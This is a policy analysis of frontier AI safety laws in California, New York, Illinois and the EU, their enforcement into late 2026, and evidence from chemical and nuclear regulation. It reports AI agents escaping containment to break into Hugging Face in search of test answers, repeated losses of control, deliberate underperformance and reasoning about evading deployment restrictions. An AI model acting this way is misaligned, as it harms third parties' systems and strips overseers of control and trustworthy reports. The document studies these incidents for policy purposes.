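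Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. Each year an independent auditor must examine whether a large developer has followed its framework and the law's other safety requirements. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material failure to comply. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework keeps risk low enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit.

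### Which failures developers must report

The states share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four parts require actual harm:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.

The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

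This definition may be too narrow to have covered the Hugging Face breach, the most serious known escape of 2026. No one was reported hurt, so only the fourth part could plausibly have applied. OpenAI's models got around its controls, but the company could have argued that the models exploited a technical flaw without deceiving anyone, or that the breach didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law meant to warn governments of danger should leave less room for such arguments.

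The public will learn even less than the governments, because the reports are exempt from public-records laws. Each state will instead publish annual anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The laws don't require developers to report how many hours of testing they run, so outsiders couldn't calculate a failure rate.

The confidential summaries of risks from internal use may be more informative about misalignment because they cover models before release. Developers normally submit them every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

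### The European code

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for the providers of such models:

- evaluate the models
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the models and the equipment they run on.

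The code of practice is a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and TechInformed, a technology news site, found no Chinese companies among the early signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

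The Safety and Security chapter requires more than the state laws do. Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory must identify and analyse the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must always consider four kinds of risk, including loss of control, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains.

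Some less prominent rules in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) directly concern institutional learning. A signatory must estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, so it has a reason to prepare safeguards in advance. When it changes its framework, it must record how and why. At least once a year after a model's release, it must review where it failed to follow its framework and, if it might fail again, write a plan to prevent this. Serious incidents and near misses can trigger an earlier review, whereas the state laws mostly ignore near misses. The AI Office also receives the framework without redactions.

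But a signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office could in principle object that these criteria are too weak, because the signatory has to justify them and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. To object convincingly, the Office would need experts who understand the models about as well as the developers do.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. In a statement printed with the chapter, they supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier developments. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but noted estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the scope,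 the staff may spend much of their time on models that pose little danger.

### What California gave up

SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the earlier bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm.

Newsom argued that the bill would restrict every use of frontier AI and did not suit the pace of technological change. He had a point about pace, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind later dropped fixed testing intervals that had seemed sensible in 2023 and 2024, and a law with similar details might have become outdated too. But the pace of change is a poor argument against requiring a reliable way to stop a model. Developers will need one however the technology changes, as the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September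 2026 illustrates.

Unlike anything in SB 53, liability would have given a company a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe even if its framework didn't mention the danger. The deterrent would still have been limited, because no company could pay for the worst catastrophes and some of them would leave nobody alive to sue.

The legislature weakened SB 53 further before passing it. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Illinois has since restored a form of outside audit, but none of the three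 state laws restores the shutdown requirement or the liability for catastrophic harm.

### Trust but verify

The main defence of SB 53 is that it produces the evidence for better laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they set out principles based on "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain the reasoning:

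1. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, while late rules may leave society exposed.
2. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law should let them design their own safety practices.
3. In return, they should disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies should check it.
4. The evidence should then guide later policy.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

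The argument is reasonable, but it does little to show that hazard is already falling. Disclosure can make companies more careful because they know outsiders will read what they publish, though most of the expected benefit comes from later policy that doesn't exist yet. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028 or publish its first summary of incidents until 2029. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold between January 2027 and January 2029. Legislators may not receive evidence about one generation of models until developers have replaced those models several times.

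Verification is also weaker than the slogan suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so California has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly addresses this objection. Singer and colleagues also consider SB 53 insufficient. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

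One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both developers that the law covers. Another writer now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

Legislators have added requirements over time. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added the audit. Neither change was a response to the Hugging Face breach, the most important evidence of 2026, because the Illinois legislature had finished its work before the breach happened. It is still unknown whether disclosures under SB 53 will lead to stricter rules.

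### Do the laws reward vague promises?

In all three states, the Attorney General can seek a fine if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. This turns a promise the company could once ignore into a legal duty, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer promises to test its models every three months and has a 20% chance each year of missing a deadline. If the state has an 80% chance of noticing a missed deadline and imposing a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $160,000 a year. The developer can avoid this by hiring enough people to finish every test on time, which is presumably what legislators want. It can also promise only to test "as appropriate", which costs almost nothing and doesn't make anyone safer.

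Being candid also becomes riskier for companies. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that an evaluation was three days late. If its legal framework set a fixed testing deadline, such an admission would mean admitting a violation.

The fines are small enough that a large developer wouldn't rewrite its safety policy just to avoid them. Its lawyers would probably worry more about bad publicity and about creating evidence for people who might sue the company for other reasons. Those concerns also give the company a reason to make only vague promises.

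The laws require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly weaken a promise, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025. But the developer needs no one's permission, and a weak justification might satisfy the law, so a developer that is about to break a rule in its framework can change the rule first.

New York's wording offers more protection than California's or Illinois's because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while the other two states require only a description of how it approaches them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless describes the frameworks required by New York and California as identical. New York's regulator could make rules specifying how much detail is enough. Without such a rule, developers with vague frameworks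 may even fare better in an audit like the one in Illinois, because an auditor can easily find a missed deadline but can hardly find a failure to act "as appropriate".

### The legal frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European code, and keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that its internal practices sometimes go further. The table shows how easily outsiders could tell if OpenAI broke some of that framework's promises.

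| Subject | OpenAI's promise | Could outsiders identify a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the framework | At least every 12 months | Yes, if OpenAI publishes the result |
| Explaining material changes | Within 30 days | Yes |
| Testing models before release | A set of evaluations for every covered model | Mostly |
| Assessing risk during development | "May" happen at any stage | No |
| Consulting outside experts | "May" happen | No |
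| Releasing a model | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Hardly, because OpenAI doesn't define the acceptable level precisely |
| Loss of control | Three levels of capability, mostly "exploratory" | Hardly, because no specific safeguards go with them |

OpenAI's most precise promises concern paperwork, and their 12-month and 30-day periods come from the law. Where the law leaves the substance to the developer, OpenAI mostly avoids firm commitments. For example, a model at the highest level for loss of control could act so stealthily that monitoring could not rule out its evading human control. OpenAI's legal framework doesn't specify what the company would do with such a model, and it has no equivalent of the 2025 Preparedness Framework's explicit promise to halt development of a Critical model.

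Even a firm statement about security can be hard to enforce. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it ran models in isolated environments with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited connections to the outside. Two months later, its models escaped from such an environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could still maintain that the statement was true, because it had taken these precautions, though not well enough, and hadn't guaranteed in the statement that they would work.

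This fits the theory that penalties encourage vague promises but doesn't prove it. Stelling and colleagues found the same noncommittal phrases in voluntary frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so OpenAI might have written this way without any threat of a fine. The division into two documents is better evidence, because if OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, it can argue that this document isn't the framework SB 53 requires it to follow. That argument might not protect OpenAI completely, since SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

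Anthropic similarly separated its legal and voluntary commitments in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy. Even if that policy had been its legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published a justification, which it did anyway.

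The legal documents have a clear advantage in that a company can't choose which risks to leave out. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations from its voluntary policy in 2026, but SB 53 still includes those weapons, and cyberattacks by unsupervised models, in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 but covers harmful manipulation in its legal framework, as the European code requires. The laws therefore set a minimum for which risks a framework must cover, but not for how strict its promises about them must be.

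### Federal promises and proposals

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, but the six companies that signed it have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

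If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but they could abandon the arrangement without breaking any law. Its value will depend largely on whether the standards apply to models in training and internal use, where the failures of 2026 happened.

Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

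| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

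The state laws most obviously lack the power to block a model. That power would let a government stop a release even if the company had followed its own framework perfectly. But the approval the MONITOR Act requires would come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

The SAFE AI Act addresses misalignment most directly. Its evaluators would have a legal right to work inside the companies, while METR needs Anthropic's invitation. Its liability rule would cover harm that the developer never intended, which is the usual result of misalignment. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so the Act could slow the growth of exposure as well as improve safeguards. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which means the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. None of the three proposals would override stronger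 state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue.

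## Enforcement of the frontier AI laws so far

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have fined a developer under a frontier AI law. California has sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face, but under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state says SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group argued that OpenAI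 had broken the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

The framework required these safeguards before OpenAI used a model rated High for cybersecurity internally on a large scale. A separate rule about reports on such safeguards applied only to High models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI in effect applied this autonomy condition to the first rule too, saying that a model needed the safeguards only if it had High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

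OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence that the model did not need the safeguards was weak. The company said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed, though it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports mixed evidence. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved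 long-horizon autonomy". But it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The improved autonomy may also still fall short of the level that requires the safeguards.

OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. Under the same standard, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before skipping the safeguards, and it had no test that could do so.

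The missing safeguards mattered in practice. The cyber protections that OpenAI described were mainly aimed at malicious users: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, restricting suspicious accounts and checking some customers' identities. Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It rarely acted covertly, but it sometimes deliberately did badly on science questions and sometimes reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its own deployment. The sabotage tests were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage, so they showed ability more than inclination.

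The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

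The case shows how hard even that modest duty is to enforce. To prove a violation, the state would have to show that OpenAI misread its own rule about an ability that nobody can measure reliably. A similar case might now be even harder to prove, because OpenAI has since separated its legal framework from its Preparedness Framework.

### Why the breach fell outside SB 53

California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

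This conclusion is unsurprising given the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Apart from one narrow provision on models that deceive their developers, an incident counts only if it causes actual harm, such as an injury. OpenAI's agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face but injured nobody. SB 53 shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already meet the definition.

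Luck partly determines whether an escape injures anyone. OpenAI's models attacked a platform for AI developers because they inferred it might hold the answers to their test. If they had expected to find the answers on a hospital's servers, the same containment failure could have hurt patients. The developer's safeguards would have been equally bad, but the state would have been entitled to a report only if someone had been hurt.

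A threshold based on harm can therefore hide a long series of failures. Suppose that one escape in 200 injures somebody (an invented figure). A developer could then have 80 escapes with a 67% chance that none of them injured anyone. Officials would learn of the problem only after an escape caused an injury, and for misalignment the first harmful escape could be very serious.

California is due to publish its first annual summary of reported incidents in January 2027. If companies have reported only what the law requires, the summary may omit the most important AI safety failure of 2026.

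Requiring companies to report everything could easily overwhelm a small office with minor reports. Companies have investigated thousands of possible loss-of-control events since July, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But legislators could define incidents by what a model did. A rule that covered every unauthorised entry into someone else's system would have included the breach and excluded most trivial errors.

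More reports would be of limited use without proper investigation. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep, so officials may have to rely on the developer's own account of what went wrong.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, and sign the narrower law.

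### OpenAI's call for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

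The proposal would close part of the gap. The monitoring rule would cover conduct that "could" compromise an outsider, so a developer would have to watch for dangerous behaviour before anyone got hurt. But it concerns only harm to third parties. A model that quietly sabotaged the training of its successor would not meet OpenAI's definition of a serious incident, although such sabotage may be one of the more dangerous forms of misalignment. The proposed cybersecurity requirements might prevent some of it, depending on how legislators wrote them.

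Some observers suspect that OpenAI also had a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, head of the AI control systems company AI Squared, says stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies. Smaller rivals would have to pay for safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which would slow them down. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it was asking Newsom for fewer state requirements. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote.

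The timing gives this suspicion some support. OpenAI had announced its own monitoring requirement three days earlier, so the amendment would make its rivals pay for something it was already paying for. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenues above $500 million. If legislators kept that limit, the amendment would mainly affect OpenAI's large competitors, and most start-ups would be exempt. Kimura's worry would apply if the rules were later extended to smaller companies.

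Kimura also accepts that the rules could favour OpenAI and still be necessary. In judging the hazard, the effect of the rule matters more than OpenAI's motive. A monitoring duty would be most valuable at companies that would not otherwise monitor their models. It would also make it harder for OpenAI to drop its own monitoring once public attention moved on.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

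In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach. On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The same day, he called the matter a top priority and said his office was looking very closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

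The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by assuring it that experiments were under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies.

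The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds:

- **Unfair competition:** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- **Public nuisance:** The state can act against interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

The most informative allegation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI admitted this to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, and the totals alone don't show a trend. Still, an investigation revealed the larger number when SB 53's reporting rules had not.

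The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated constructively with the attorney general, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents of their own, which supports his first point somewhat but does little to rebut the claim that OpenAI ignored warnings or misled the public. OpenAI and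 the state also disagree about whether the company cooperated, and no court has yet decided who is right.

### What the state could win

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion.

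A court order could matter more than the money. The state wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. Such an order could impose requirements on training and testing, where the failures of 2026 happened, and OpenAI couldn't avoid those requirements by revising a framework.

The court would first have to decide what adequate safeguards are, and existing practice may not help much. Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An order based on what most companies do might therefore be weak, and it could become outdated if the case takes years.

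The lawsuit may make other developers more reluctant to look for incidents or describe them candidly, because OpenAI's admission about 80 incidents is now evidence against it. But the state is suing OpenAI partly for telling the public too little, which gives companies a reason to disclose more. Which effect is stronger will probably depend on whether the state treats companies that report their failures promptly better than those that wait for a subpoena.

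### A case built on older laws

The laws California chose to sue under suggest that SB 53 was of little use against the most serious known AI escape of 2026. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers practices that other laws make unlawful. But the complaint does not list SB 53 as a basis for the case, and the state could probably have brought much the same lawsuit if SB 53 had never existed.

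*California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that legislators deliberately wrote the unfair competition law broadly to cover new kinds of misconduct. It is somewhat reassuring that a developer can therefore face legal consequences for a danger no legislator foresaw, but the developer may not learn exactly what the law required until a court has ruled.

Other plaintiffs have turned to general laws. Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the unfair competition law. The incidents they cite include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Florida, which is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law, sued OpenAI in June, alleging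 that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

The two claims in California's lawsuit give developers different incentives. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends partly on its assurances about safety, so a company could reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less. SB 53 creates the same incentive by penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks. The nuisance claim depends on what OpenAI's agents did to other people's systems, so a company can avoid that kind of liability only by containing its models better. A ruling that accepts the nuisance claim could therefore do more to reduce the hazard from misalignment than a ruling about misleading statements.

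OpenAI made most of its improvements so far before the state sued, so the lawsuit can't explain them. It introduced its new monitoring in August, before Bonta announced the investigation. It redesigned its training environments after the September escape, when the investigation had begun but the state had not yet sued. Fear of legal action may have contributed, but OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to act.

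### Europe, New York and Illinois

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. For example, an escape might not be reportable if it involved only a research model that the developer never put on the European market.

The breach was a poor test of European enforcement, however, because the AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and it can fine developers that refuse. It does not appear to have announced any fine or withdrawal in the first four months. Developers also have until August 2027, about eight more months, to bring models they released before August 2025 into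 compliance with the Act.

New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their main requirements. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has another year to prepare. New York's regulator will give an early sign of how strict it intends to be when it decides whether to make rules about how much detail a framework must contain.

| Law | Enforcement possible from | Time elapsed by early December 2026 | Publicly known penalties |
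|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 11 months | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | 4 months | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | – | – |
| Illinois, main duties | January 2028 | – | – |

The absence of penalties could mean that developers are complying, that regulators are not trying very hard, or that the laws prohibit too little. The record is too short to tell which. For example, a determined regulator that would impose a penalty under SB 53 once every two years on average would still have about a 63% chance of imposing none in the first eleven months. If someone had thought California's regulator was equally likely to be this determined or to never impose a penalty, eleven months without one should raise their confidence that it never will from 50% to only about 61%.

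Cases also take time. California took four months to sue over a breach that OpenAI had publicly admitted, and a dispute over what a framework means may take much longer. Any investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex could still be under way.

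## Evidence from other industries on safety rules and accident rates

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to measure whether they reduce harm. But chemical plants, mines and factories have followed similar rules for decades, and researchers have counted their injuries, accidents and toxic releases. The rules with the best record of lowering these numbers let informed outsiders check companies and put pressure on them. Voluntary codes did worse, though one may have prevented accidents.

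### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and at the end of the decade its main US trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member company had to adopt.

The code resembled a frontier safety framework. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, so companies chose their own targets. They assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the first decade.

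King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the code using the toxic releases that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

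The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. An observer could easily have credited the maturing code for the fall in pollution. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

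A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it.

### Why the same code may have prevented accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that the code prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

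The size of this effect is very uncertain. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, so the benefit appears only after adjusting for the kinds of companies that joined. The researchers made this adjustment using pollution rules that gave some companies a reason to join but should not have affected accidents directly. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they got a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. The larger estimate, based on the pollution rules, was significant only at the 10% level, according to their presentation (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*).

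They have a plausible explanation for the contrast with pollution. Accidents cost a company money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them by paying more attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment and may bring the company no profit. A voluntary code may therefore work where companies already have a reason to follow it.

That is mildly encouraging for AI containment, since OpenAI's escaping models also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. It is less encouraging for catastrophic misalignment, because most of the harm would fall on other people and the necessary safeguards can delay valuable models.

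The benefit may also have faded. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. The code may have helped mainly in its early years, or other companies may have caught up with members.

### What outside certification added

Members didn't always meet even the code's easy requirements, such as making their policies public. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member facilities to ask nine questions about those policies, and only about one in ten answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

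From 2005 the association made every member hire an independent certifier. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data from 1,136 facilities to compare members with non-members before and after this change, and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions.

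These results are a reason for caution about audits like the one Illinois will require, because the certifiers also examined management practices. But serious accidents are rare enough that the accident study could have missed a modest benefit.

The code also had a benefit for the industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its programme. King and Lenox had pointed out that the industry was protecting its shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think as well as by reducing the danger. AI companies share a reputation in much the same way, so their frameworks could reassure the public without making models safer.

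### Peer inspection with a regulator behind it

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The institute inspects its members' plants. Like the chemical association, it belongs to the industry, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act on its findings. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice given the commission its own assessment of a member. The commission then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

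King and Lenox cite a 1994 book on the institute by Joseph Rees. Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and noted that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them.

This evidence is weaker than that from the chemical studies. Every US nuclear operator belongs to the institute, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. But the case is a good guide to what might make peer inspection work. Frontier AI also has few companies, and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. Unlike the nuclear operators, however, AI companies compete fiercely, and METR can't pass its findings to a US regulator with the power to shut down a dangerous model.

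### Laws that make companies write their own plans

In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Like California's SB 53, these laws let each company decide what to put in its plan.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this difference between states to study just over 31,000 factories. Those that had to write plans reduced their toxic releases more than other factories did and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. This is some of the best evidence that a law can reduce harm without setting a required level of safety.

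Its main measure was the total weight of the chemicals released, so a pound of a mild solvent counted as much as a pound of arsenic. States that passed such laws may also have differed from other states in ways that are hard to adjust for. Planning probably helps most when a solution exists and managers haven't looked for it. A factory may find it can use less solvent just by reviewing its processes, but an AI developer that reviews its training may find no known way to make a very capable model reliably safe.

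It is much harder to show that requiring companies to plan for risks prevents rare catastrophes. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report for the US pipeline safety regulator, explains that such rules presume steady attention to risk makes disasters less likely, even if nobody can prove it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the United States required offshore operators to adopt safety management systems. Many drilling companies already had them because other countries required them, so it is hard to tell what the American rule changed. The effect of SB 53 is hard to measure for the same reason, since the leading AI developers had frameworks before it took effect.

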